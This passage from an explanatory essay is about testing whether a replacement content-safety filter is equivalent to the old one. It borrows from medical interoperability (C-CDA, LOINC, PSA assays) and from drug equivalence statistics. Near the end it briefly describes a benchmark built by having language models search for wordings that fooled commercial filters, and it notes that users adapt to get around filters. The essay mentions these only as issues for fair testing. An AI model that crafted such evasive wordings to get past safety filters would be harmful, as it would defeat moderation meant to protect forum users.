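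The contract in the running example sends messages without a score to a human reviewer. If nobody reads that reviewer's list, it becomes an unknown queue. An operator can guard against this by checking that the numbers of messages published, blocked and reviewed add up to the number that entered the application.

### Passing the format check

From 2014, a US incentive program required certified record systems to produce patient summaries in an HL7 format called C-CDA. D'Amore and colleagues, in a project called the SMART C-CDA Collaborative, collected 91 sample documents from 21 products and closely inspected one from each product. They recorded 615 errors and inconsistencies. In one document, a drug had the code for penicillin but was labeled codeine in the text next to it.

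D'Amore and colleagues also ran two automatic checks on the 21 documents. The official validator used in certification, which mostly tests structure, found no errors in ten of them. The second check was a scorecard from one of the researchers, which tests, for example, whether the codes and units are valid. Scores ranged from 23% to 100%, with an average of 63%. The two results were uncorrelated (R² below 0.01), so a buyer could not predict the content score from a clean validator result. The researchers had expected this, since the tools examine different things. Several vendors said they had worked mainly toward passing the validator.

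Many of the 615 findings are variations that the standard allows rather than mistakes, such as 12 ways of writing a telephone number. Software can tidy up some of these variations. The samples also described fictional patients and came from vendors who volunteered, so real documents may well have been worse. SMART Health IT went further in a later reply, *C-CDAs — What are they good for?*, saying that software could not correctly and unambiguously read all the structured data in any randomly chosen certified document.

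The studies of LOINC test whether shared codes solve the problem. A code specifies six attributes of a test, including the substance, the type of sample and the kind of quantity. Laboratories often choose the wrong one:

- *A Survey of LOINC Code Selection Practices Among Participants* (2020) found that 54 of 275 reported codes (19.6%) were wrong, and two didn't exist. Only 4.7% of the laboratories asked had replied, so the true rate could be quite different.
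- Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps and Similarities in Research Use LOINC Codes*, had experts review 962 codes from seven Korean university hospitals. They judged 82.3% acceptable.
- Cholan, Pappas and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding laboratory testing data*, compared the codes that five US medical centers used with those that the test manufacturers recommended. They differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%).

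Many of the differences counted in the last figure are harmless. Often the hospital's code was valid but less specific, for example because it left out the measuring method. Other differences could mislead a program. For example, two hospitals labeled a kidney test as reporting mass per volume, while the manufacturer's code was for moles per volume. The same number represents a different concentration in each unit.

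Bhargava, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *A 20-Year Evaluation of LOINC*, examined 130 VA facilities and found that coding had improved, with 99% of laboratory results carrying a LOINC code by 2018. The codes were also generally more often correct, but correctness still varied considerably from test to test.

Stram, Gigliotti and colleagues (2020) note that even two tests with the same, properly chosen code may not be equivalent enough for their results to be combined. PSA is probably an example, since the calibration standard isn't one of the six attributes. Likewise, two filters can both correctly call a category "harassment" and still give scores that aren't comparable.

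### What medicine built in response

Medicine's remedies address different parts of the problem, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Codes for missing values.** In HL7's document format, a sender can mark an empty field as unknown, not asked, or asked but not answered. FHIR has a similar list that includes "not performed", "unsupported" and "error". With such a code, a filter could report that it never checked an image for harassment. But the codes work only if senders use them precisely. D'Amore and colleagues found documents with the invalid code "UNC", probably a typo for "UNK" (unknown). The validator caught that error, but the rules let vendors leave a drug's dose and timing empty. This was a bigger problem because the receiver couldn't tell whether the doctor didn't know the dose or the software never exported it.

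A program that receives a FHIR record can ignore most of its fields, but not the *modifier elements*, which can change the meaning of the fields around them. For example, a drug order has a field named `doNotPerform`. If it is true, the order forbids the drug, and a program that skipped the field would read the order as a prescription. FHIR therefore requires receivers to check modifier elements, and to refuse or flag a record with a modifying extension they don't understand.

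any-guardrail could use such a rule for the separate field that records an unreadable WildGuard verdict. At present a program is free to overlook that field. As a modifier element, it would oblige the program to treat the result as a failure. The idea is sound, but there seems to be little published evidence on how often FHIR receivers obey the requirement.

**Reference materials** are samples with an agreed content, against which every manufacturer can calibrate. They have the best supporting evidence. Kaufmann, Pellegrino and colleagues (2024) report in *Interassay Variability and Clinical Implications of Five Different Prostate-specific Antigen Assays* that the variability between PSA assays in quality-control programs fell from over 20% in 1995 to about 7% in 2015, after the WHO standard and years of work by manufacturers.

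Their own results are less encouraging. They tested blood from 76 men with five assays, at least four of which were calibrated to the WHO materials. The table compares Roche's assay, which has a recommended cutoff of 4, with the other four.

| Assay | Average difference from Roche | Range for about 95% of samples | Manufacturer's cutoff (ng/mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckman | −20.7% | −31.5% to −9.8% | 3.1 |
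| Abbott | −15.2% | −27.9% to −2.4% | 4 |
| Diasorin | −6.1% | −28.0% to +15.8% | 3.2 |
| Brahms | +9.6% | −9.4% to +28.5% | 4 |

Beckman's assay differs most from Roche's on average, but its lower cutoff offsets nearly all of the difference. Abbott's cutoff doesn't offset its difference, so a value of 4 on Abbott's assay corresponds to about 4.7 on Roche's. Diasorin's assay looks close to Roche's on average but is the least predictable for an individual patient, which no conversion factor can correct.

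One reason for the remaining spread is that PSA circulates in free and bound forms, and the assays' antibodies don't pick up all forms equally. The mixture is fixed in a reference sample but varies between patients. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which Roche's assay gave almost exactly the expected values for the WHO material but not for patients' samples. A filter could similarly reproduce the agreed scores on a reference set but not on a forum's own posts.

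**Side-by-side runs.** Before a laboratory switches methods, it can measure the same patients' samples with both the old and the new one. Jansen and colleagues' comparison used 106 samples, which were enough to reveal the shift and calculate its effect on biopsies. *Comparison Between a New PSA Assay With the Well‐Established Beckman Coulter Immunoassay* shows that laboratories still need such comparisons, because results from different PSA assays aren't interchangeable even with the WHO standard.

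Stephan and colleagues recommend that every PSA report state the assay's manufacturer and calibration. This takes almost no effort but is not always done. *The evolving role of PSA in prostate cancer screening*, a recent review, describes screening programs that apply a cutoff of 3 without accounting for differences between assays, and two of these programs don't report which assay they used. Guidance from Lombardy, in Italy, does require laboratories to name the assay.

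A correct mapping also has to reach the people who need it. Cholan and colleagues studied files in which manufacturers list the right LOINC code for each of their tests, and concluded that supplying the files was not enough. Federal rules directed laboratories to such a file for COVID-19 tests, and 11 of 14 codes for those tests matched, compared with 184 of 317 for other tests. The rules may have raised the match rate, but 14 tests are too few to establish that.

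### Where the comparison breaks down

PSA is a substance, so if two assays disagree, a chemist can prepare a vial with a known amount and see which one is off. Safety filters can't be checked this way, because nobody can prepare a message with a known amount of harm. The closest substitute is a set of messages that people have labeled, but Vidgen and colleagues found that people who share one definition can still label very differently. An operator can adopt one group's labels as the standard, but that is a policy choice, and another operator may have good reasons to choose differently.

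Errors are also easier to spot in a physical quantity. *Assessing the practice of data quality evaluation* describes a research network whose patients appeared to be impossibly tall. Some hospitals had sent heights in centimeters where the format called for inches, so a person 170 centimeters tall appeared as 170 inches, or over 14 feet. The error stood out because everyone knows roughly how tall people are, whereas an average risk score of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would not look absurd to anyone.

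Converting results is also simpler for blood tests than for filters. In Kaufmann and colleagues' samples, each assay's total PSA correlated almost perfectly with Roche's (r² of at least 0.97), so a single factor could correct much of the difference. Two filters can rank the same messages differently as well as score them on different scales.

The most serious difference from blood testing is that people who post threats can adapt to the test. If the industry published a reference set of harmful messages, attackers could study it for gaps. Vendors could also train on it, and their filters would then agree only on messages in the set. The set's maintainers would have to withhold part of it and replace messages regularly, which would make scores from different years harder to compare, a problem that WHO reference samples don't have.

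These objections weaken the case for reference materials much more than the case for the other remedies. The unknown queue had nothing to do with chemistry. Whether a filter checked a message is a yes-or-no question, like whether an order reached the clinic. Codes for missing values, fields that a receiver must not skip and counts that have to add up would work for filters as they do for hospitals, if vendors and operators use them.

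The move to ICD-10-CM is a closer parallel to harm definitions than PSA is. Whether a stab wound counts as an assault depends on the doctor's notes and the coding rules, just as whether a remark counts as harassment depends on a policy. Neither judgment can be checked against a physical standard. People in medicine wrote down the rules, marked which translations were only approximate, and measured the breaks afterward. Operators can do all three with harm categories, and they can measure the break before the switch if both filters are still running.

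An operator can also run two filters side by side to compare their scores, but the result has a narrower use. A laboratory that has established the relation between two PSA calibrations can use it for years, because the two scales stay fixed. The relation between two filters holds only for the messages in the comparison and the versions that scored them, so the operator has to run the comparison again if either vendor retrains its model or the forum's users start to write differently.

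## How to test whether two filters are equivalent

Two filters that read the same messages will almost always disagree about some of them, so a test has to show that the differences are small enough to accept. Drug regulators face the same problem with generic drugs, which must work as well as the original but don't have to be exact copies. Most of the regulators' statistical method also works for filters.

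### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Suppose an operator tests both filters on the same 100 harmful messages. The old filter catches 85 and the new one catches 78. Twelve messages are caught only by the old filter and five only by the new one. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.14, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the filters were equally good. This is above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the operator reports "no significant difference". But the 95% confidence interval for the change in recall runs from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 1, so the new filter could be much worse.

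A test for a difference assumes that there is none unless strong evidence shows otherwise. An operator who wants to show that two filters are equivalent is therefore more likely to succeed by collecting fewer messages. Medical researchers have often made the mistake of claiming equivalence because such a test found no significant difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies of equivalence from the 1990s, 59 of which did this.

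Researchers commonly tried to repair the method by also checking that their study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987) that this leads to absurd results. Suppose that differences under 20 units don't matter and that a small study comparing two drugs finds a difference of 10. If the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in that estimate) is 6, the repaired method declares the drugs equivalent. If a more precise study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, the repaired method no longer declares them equivalent.

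A very large test has the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared AI models' safety scores with and without scaffolds, the software that organizes a model's work into steps. One common scaffold lowered the average score by 0.8 points. With more than 60,000 scored answers in the study, that drop was statistically significant, but it was well within the 2 points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

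### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann's alternative reverses the burden of proof. The researcher fixes a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter, and starts from the assumption that the products differ by at least that much. The data then have to refute two claims:

- The new product is worse by Δ or more.
- The new product is better by Δ or more.

If one-sided tests reject both claims at the 5% level, the products count as equivalent. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −Δ and +Δ. In the example with a margin of 20 units, the precise study shows equivalence, with an interval from about 6 to 14. The imprecise study doesn't, because its interval runs from about −1 to 21 and so extends past the margin. Each test can use the 5% level, although running two tests would normally call for a stricter one. *Multiple testing*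 (2026) explains that a product can't be much worse and much better at once, so at most one of the two claims is true, and the risk of wrongly rejecting a true one stays at 5%.

Regulators use this procedure to approve generic drugs. According to *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products*, between 18 and 60 healthy volunteers take both drugs, half in each order, and researchers measure how much of the active substance reaches the blood. Usually, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must lie within 80% to 125%, limits that are symmetric for ratios because 1/0.8 = 1.25. The whole interval has to fit, so a generic measured as 20% weaker would fail. If the interval extends about 10% in each direction, the measured ratio must be between 88% and 114%.

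Laboratories can use the same procedure when they replace a manual test with an automated one. *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures* recommends it partly because noisy data don't make it easier to pass, as they do with a test for a difference.

Operators usually don't mind if a new filter catches more harm, so they can use a *non-inferiority test*, which checks only that the new filter is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes it as a one-sided equivalence test that needs fewer participants for the same chance of success. The table shows how to read a 90% interval for the change in recall when the margin is 2 points.

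| Interval (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1.5 to +1.2 | Equivalent |
| −1.5 to −0.2 | Equivalent, although slightly worse |
| −1.5 to +4.0 | Non-inferior, but not shown to be equivalent |
| −3.0 to +1.0 | Neither a difference nor non-inferiority shown |
| −6.0 to −2.5 | Worse by more than the margin |

The fourth row is the result that people most often misreport as "the same".

### A procedure from borrowed parts

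There seems to be no published equivalence test or standard for replacing safety filters. Mozilla.ai's rule in *Benchmarks & Model Cards* comes closest, but it only determines which scores may be compared, not how close they have to be. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). IT Brief UK's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026) reports that the security testing firm NSS Labs has published a framework for independent tests of guardrails. Both are for testing a system, not for deciding whether it can replace another.

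The procedure below is therefore assembled from drug regulation, laboratory practice and machine learning:

1. Write the contract, and fix the margins before seeing any results.
2. Collect messages from real traffic and add rare harms.
3. Have people label the messages under the operator's own harm definition.
4. Reset the new filter's threshold to a fixed false alarm rate.
5. Run both filters on the same messages and compare their verdicts one by one.
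6. Repeat the comparison for each important class of harm, language and type of input.
7. Test separately what happens when the filter gives no usable answer.
8. Run the new filter *in shadow*, on live traffic but without acting on its output, before switching.

### Collecting and labeling messages

If 1% of messages are harmful, an operator would have to label about 200,000 random messages to find 2,000 harmful ones. Using the old filter's log of blocked messages would take less labeling, but it would bias the comparison. The old filter caught everything in the log, so its recall there is 100% and the new filter can at best match it.

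*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery, offers the useful rule that evidence for a replacement must be able to fail in different ways from both the old safety check and the new one. For a forum, such evidence could include users' reports, threads that moderators have read in full, and a random sample of messages that neither filter flagged. Because these sources overrepresent some harms, the operator should reweight the results to match the mix in real traffic before reporting a total.

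Easy messages, such as crude insults that every filter catches, can also hide differences between filters. Oczkowski (2014) warns in *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* that anything that makes two treatments look more alike than they are biases a trial toward non-inferiority. Easy messages belong in the sample if they are common on the forum, but the operator should also report results on the harder messages separately.

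Messages from the same thread or author resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated messages. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) presents a non-inferiority test for such grouped data. If 2,000 messages come in threads of ten and the results within a thread have a correlation of 0.1, a standard approximation is that they carry as much information as about 2,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or 1,050, independent messages.

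The people who label the messages should apply the operator's harm definition without seeing either filter's verdict. Ready-made labels may reflect another policy. The AI company Reflection tested its own open filter on ten public benchmark sets and removed about 16% of the items because two language models agreed that the original label conflicted with the company's policy (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026, *Iris Content Guard*). The benchmarks had labeled most of the removed items harmful, so a filter that followed the company's policy perfectly would have appeared to miss them if it were scored on the original labels.

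### Resetting the threshold

A new filter that catches more harm at its default threshold may simply be stricter, so a fair comparison holds the false alarm rate constant. For each model in their main test, Ovalle and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of safe items. The table shows the results for 3,195 user requests, of which 1,479 were harmful.

| Model | F1 at default setting | Harm caught at 5% false alarms | Harm caught at 10% false alarms |
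|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 66.1% | 74.9% |

DeepSeek's model looks equivalent to Reflection's filter in the first column and far worse in the second. At its default setting it flagged 8.6% of the safe requests, and its scores lie so close to 0 or 1 that raising the threshold to reach 5% also removes many correct flags. If the operator can accept 10% false alarms, the two filters perform nearly equally well. The operator should therefore take the acceptable false-alarm rate from the contract, not from a benchmark. Reflection built both the test and the top-ranked filter, so readers should treat the ranking with some caution, but the effect of the threshold doesn't depend on which filter ranked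 first.

The operator should set the threshold on one group of harmless messages and measure the results on another. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, a vendor's report on its own detector, point out that using the same items for both makes the result look slightly better than it is. When Ovalle and colleagues repeated their comparison with separate items, no model's detection rate changed by more than 1.2 points. A change of that size hardly affects a gap of 32 points, but it could decide a test with a 2-point margin. Shire and Kim also kept the two groups apart when they reset thresholds after model updates, and they repeated the random split 1,000 times so that the result would not depend on any single split.

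A threshold that just meets its target on the sample will miss it on new messages about half the time. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured a similar problem in models that choose between options supplied by the calling program. They set thresholds so that the decisions a model made alone would reach a promised accuracy. Thresholds based on the sample estimate failed to reach that accuracy reliably in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, a method that adds a safety margin for chance, reached it reliably in all 190.

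To be 95% confident that the new filter's false alarm rate is at most 5%, an operator needs to see a lower rate in testing. Out of 2,000 harmless test messages, the filter may flag no more than about 83, or 4.2%.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the operator has reset the threshold and now runs both filters on 2,000 harmful messages:

| | New filter catches | New filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter catches | 1,610 | 90 |
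| Old filter misses | 70 | 230 |

The old filter's recall is 85% (1,700 of 2,000) and the new one's is 84% (1,680). The 90 messages in the upper right are negative flips. The operator wants to know if the new filter is non-inferior, using a fixed margin of 2 points.

Let *b* be the number that only the old filter catches, *c* the number that only the new one catches, and *n* the total.

1. The change in recall is (*c* − *b*) / *n* = (70 − 90) / 2,000 = −0.010, a loss of 1 point.
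2. McNemar's test, the usual test for a difference in paired verdicts, looks only at the 160 disagreements. If the filters were equally good, about half would favor each. The test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 400 / 160 = 2.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.11.
3. The standard error of the change is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √159.8 / 2,000 = 0.0063.
4. The one-sided 95% lower bound is −0.010 − 1.645 × 0.0063 = −0.0204, a loss of 2.04 points.

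The difference is not significant under McNemar's test, but the lower bound is just below −2 points, so the new filter has not been shown to be non-inferior. Brom and Weigang use a stricter 2.5% level for non-inferiority, which would put the bound at −2.24 points.

If the new filter misses the margin by 0.04 points, changing the margin to 2.5 would make it meaningless, because the operator must decide what difference matters before anyone knows the result. It is better to run a second test on new messages, with the number of messages fixed in advance. Adding messages to the first test until it passes would raise the risk of approving a bad filter.

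The number of harmful messages needed depends on the new filter's true recall. If the two filters disagree on 8% of harmful messages, as they do here, and have the same true recall, about 1,240 messages give an 80% chance of passing the test. If the new filter's true recall is 1 point lower, which is still within the margin, the same chance requires about 4,900.

Testing both filters on the same messages requires much less labeling. With a separate sample of 2,000 messages for each filter, the standard error would be 1.14 points instead of 0.63, and the operator would need more than three times as many messages per filter to match the paired test's precision.

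The contract in the running example also requires a minimum recall of 80%. The new filter meets this requirement, since even the lower bound for its recall is above 82%. An operator who is confident that 80% is enough could switch. The comparison with the old filter matters if the forum has come to depend on the 85% it actually gets, or if nobody had a good reason for choosing 80%.

### What the total hides

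Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 messages concern self-harm. Among these, the old filter catches 12 that the new one misses, and the new one catches 2 that the old one misses, so recall on self-harm falls by 10 points. On the other 1,900 messages, it falls by only about half a point. Self-harm makes up 5% of the sample but accounts for half the net loss, which you can't tell from the overall change of −1 point.

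Gringras found the same effect in real data. A scaffold called map-reduce, which splits a question among several copies of a model, lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. But on one set of questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8, so the average change was a poor guide to how either model would behave.

Filters need a separate test in each language for the same reason. Chua and colleagues ran 13 filters on translations of the same messages. WildGuard's F1 was 78.9 in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2.3 in Tamil. Amazon's service scored 66.5 in Singlish and 0.6 in both Chinese and Tamil. On a forum where one message in 50 is in Tamil, a drop that large in Tamil would lower overall recall by less than 2 points.

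If the operator tests ten classes for significant losses, one of them may well show a loss by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which is commonly used for this problem, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.5%. The exact version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.013 for the self-harm messages, so that loss would not count as significant after the correction.

The new filter still fails if the contract requires it to show non-inferiority in every class, because its lower bound for self-harm is a loss of about 16 points. This rule needs no correction for multiple comparisons. A filter that is too weak in one class can be wrongly approved only if it passes the test for that class by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other classes there are.

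Requiring a filter to pass every test makes good filters fail more often. A filter with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing them all. Small classes make this worse. With 100 messages, an 8% rate of disagreement, and equal gains and losses, the lower bound is still a loss of 4.7 points, so a filter with these results would fail a 2-point margin.

Even a specialist's benchmark can have too few items per category to distinguish two filters with similar catch rates. In the test by Ovalle and colleagues, each of the 14 categories had between 48 and 157 harmful requests, and between 48 and 157 harmful responses. Their filter caught 96 of the 157 requests about chemical weapons and the best of the other models caught 103, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

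A workable compromise is to require non-inferiority for the total and for a few classes where a loss would be serious, and to collect enough messages to test those. The operator can check the other classes for large drops and investigate any it finds.

### How many messages a rare harm needs

For the gravest harms an operator may care less about the comparison than about a limit on misses. Suppose the contract allows the filter to miss at most one in 1,000 credible threats of violence. If the true miss rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* threats would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about *n* = 3,000:

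*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

Statisticians call the shortcut *n* ≈ 3 / (miss rate) the *rule of three*. Brom and Weigang give a nearly identical formula and calculate that a target of 95% requires 58 cases without an error, 99% requires 298, and 99.5% requires 597.

These numbers apply only if the filter misses no threats. With one miss, the operator would need about 4,700 threats to support the same 0.1% limit. If one message in 100,000 on a forum is a credible threat, the operator would have to search 300 million messages to find 3,000 threats.

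Operators can add threats from other sources or have people write them, but the result then applies only to the kinds of threat they collected, which may differ from what users will post. Most forums can't test a promise of 99.9% recall on a rare harm, but they can check a contract that promises 95% and sends users' reports straight to a moderator.

### Missing answers and shadow running

Ovalle and colleagues count an item as wrong if a model returns no usable answer for it. This rule is sensible for a ranking because it stops models from gaining by skipping hard items. An operator needs more detail, because an outage, an unreadable verdict and a skipped message require different fixes. In the running example, a filter that fails to answer on 1% of 100,000 daily messages would send 1,000 more of them to human reviewers, even though its recall might not fall.

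The operator should count separately the messages for which a filter returns no answer, and should also trigger such cases deliberately. Useful test inputs include an empty message, a message over the length limit, an image without text, a message in a language the contract doesn't cover, and a burst of requests above the rate limit. For each, the operator checks that the application does what the contract requires. Even one unchecked message appearing on the site reveals a fault in the code, so this test needs no statistics.

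A *shadow run* then tests the new filter under real conditions while the old one continues to make the decisions. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes one for a monitor that checks the output of an AI system. On the first day, a rule against repeated text raised a false alarm about star ratings that about ten content sources legitimately repeated, and it would have done so every day. The developers corrected the rule that day, and the monitor raised no alarms in the following 26 days. Such a quiet period is good evidence about false alarms but gives little information about recall.

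*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared shadow runs with isolated tests in experiments on software for robots and similar agents. Shadow runs accounted for 40% of the faults that the two methods found before an upgrade took effect. They found every case in which the software retried failed actions erratically, while the isolated tests found none. The share may differ for filters, but their delays and retries also depend on live traffic.

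Shadow runs can also supply the labeled data. Messages on which both filters agree don't affect the difference between them, so people need to label only the disagreements. Suppose that over 100,000 messages, the old filter alone flags 700 and the new one alone flags 800. Labeling these 1,500 messages gives the following result:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old filter flags | 60 | 640 |
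| Only the new filter flags | 45 | 755 |

After a switch, the application would let through 15 more harmful messages and block 115 more harmless ones per 100,000 messages. The operator learns this without labeling the other 98,500 messages. Each filter's recall remains unknown because nobody has looked for harmful messages that both miss.

*Operationalizing AI for Good* (2025) reports a two-week shadow run of a classifier that selects news articles for humanitarian workers. The developers used labeled samples from the run to set a separate relevance threshold for each language. They required at least 85% recall and then maximized precision. Fixing recall first, rather than the false alarm rate, suits an operator who worries more about misses than false alarms.

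A shadow run is possible only while the old filter still works, so users of Perspective have to complete theirs before it closes.

### Objections

An equivalence test could block an improvement when an operator is replacing a poor filter. Taken strictly, it would reject a new filter that catches 5 points more harm, because that difference lies outside the upper margin. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem, but it can still penalize a deliberate change, such as a forum's decision to stop blocking song lyrics with swear words. The operator should declare such changes beforehand, rewrite the harm definition and label the lyrics as harmless, so that the test counts letting them through as correct. *Beyond survivorship bias* makes a similar argument about drug safety: researchers should judge a replacement against the actual biological risk and not accept agreement with a poorly supported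 old rule as evidence.

Contested labels are harder to handle. Many operators will let language models do the labeling to save money. The panel of models that labeled Reflection's training data agreed with the majority of three people on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. That is an error rate of 12% to 17%, which is large compared with a margin of 2 points. If 15% of the messages labeled harmful are really harmless and both filters treat them alike, a true loss of 2.3 points will appear as 2.0, so these labeling errors make the new filter look better than it is.

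People can check by hand the messages on which the two filters disagree, 160 of the 2,000 in the worked comparison. If the reviewers label some of these messages differently, the operator can repeat the calculation with each reviewer's labels. If the conclusion stays the same, it doesn't depend on which reviewer is right. If it changes, the operator has to decide whose standard the forum follows before any test can establish whether the filters are equivalent.

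The margin is a value judgment too, and the result can depend on it. In the worked comparison, the new filter fails with a margin of 2 points and passes with 3. The drug limits of 80% to 125% would be far too loose for recall, since they would allow it to fall from 85% to 68%. They are stricter when applied to the share of harm missed, which rises from 15% to 16%, but the new filter would still pass, because the interval for the ratio of the new share to the old is about 100% to 114%.

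Schuirmann wrote that equivalence limits should be set by experts in medicine, "not by the statistician!" For a filter, the people accountable for the consequences should choose the margin. Brom and Weigang chose a margin of 2 percentage points because it was about the smallest difference their 2,000 items could detect, and they advise a smaller one where errors have serious consequences. Converting percentage points into events makes the choice easier. On a forum with 100 harmful posts a day, a 2-point margin allows up to two more missed posts a day.

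Margins can also add up. If an operator replaces the filter five times and each new one's recall is 2 points lower than the last, every swap may pass while recall falls from 85% to 75%. The fixed floor in the contract prevents this because it stays the same when the filter changes.

Small operators can't label thousands of messages, but they can detect the worst failures with far fewer. Testing 50 harmful Tamil messages, for example, would clearly show a fall in recall from 80% to near zero. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives some idea of what a modest test can achieve. It describes a system that retrained a safety classifier after signs of trouble and accepted an update only if it passed a check on 300 labeled items. Recall rose in 44 of the 79 accepted updates, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, by at most 4.1 points. These changes were measured on the same items used to decide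 acceptance, so the results on new messages would probably be somewhat worse.

A small test can't show that two filters are equivalent, so an operator who has run one should say only that it found no large loss. Vendors can more easily pay for larger tests. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026) points out that equivalence tests give a manufacturer a reason to run large, careful studies, because a small one can't establish that a product is low-risk. A vendor that advertises a "drop-in replacement" could likewise publish paired results for each class of harm. If a downloaded filter fails, more training may help, but it is hard to predict how many labeled examples that will take. Brom and Weigang needed between 250 and 8,000, depending on the subject, to make an open model non-inferior to a commercial one with the same interface, and on a dataset of fact-checked claims,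 no number they tried was enough.

The last objection is that a fixed test set doesn't show how people will adapt to the new filter. Users have already learned which words the old filter blocks and found ways around them, so the harmful messages in recent traffic are unusually hard for it to catch. The new filter may catch them easily, but its advantage could shrink once users have studied it.

The benchmark from Chua and colleagues has a version of this bias. They created some of its messages by having language models search for wordings that fooled five filters, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. Four of the five were also among the 13 systems they compared, so the test was probably harder for those four than for the others. An operator can make the comparison fairer by attacking the old and new filters with equal effort and adding the successful wordings from both to the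 test.

Even so, the result describes only one period, so after the switch the operator needs newly labeled messages as well as a control set. For a medium-sized forum, a few hundred new messages a month, drawn partly from users' reports, would be a reasonable start.
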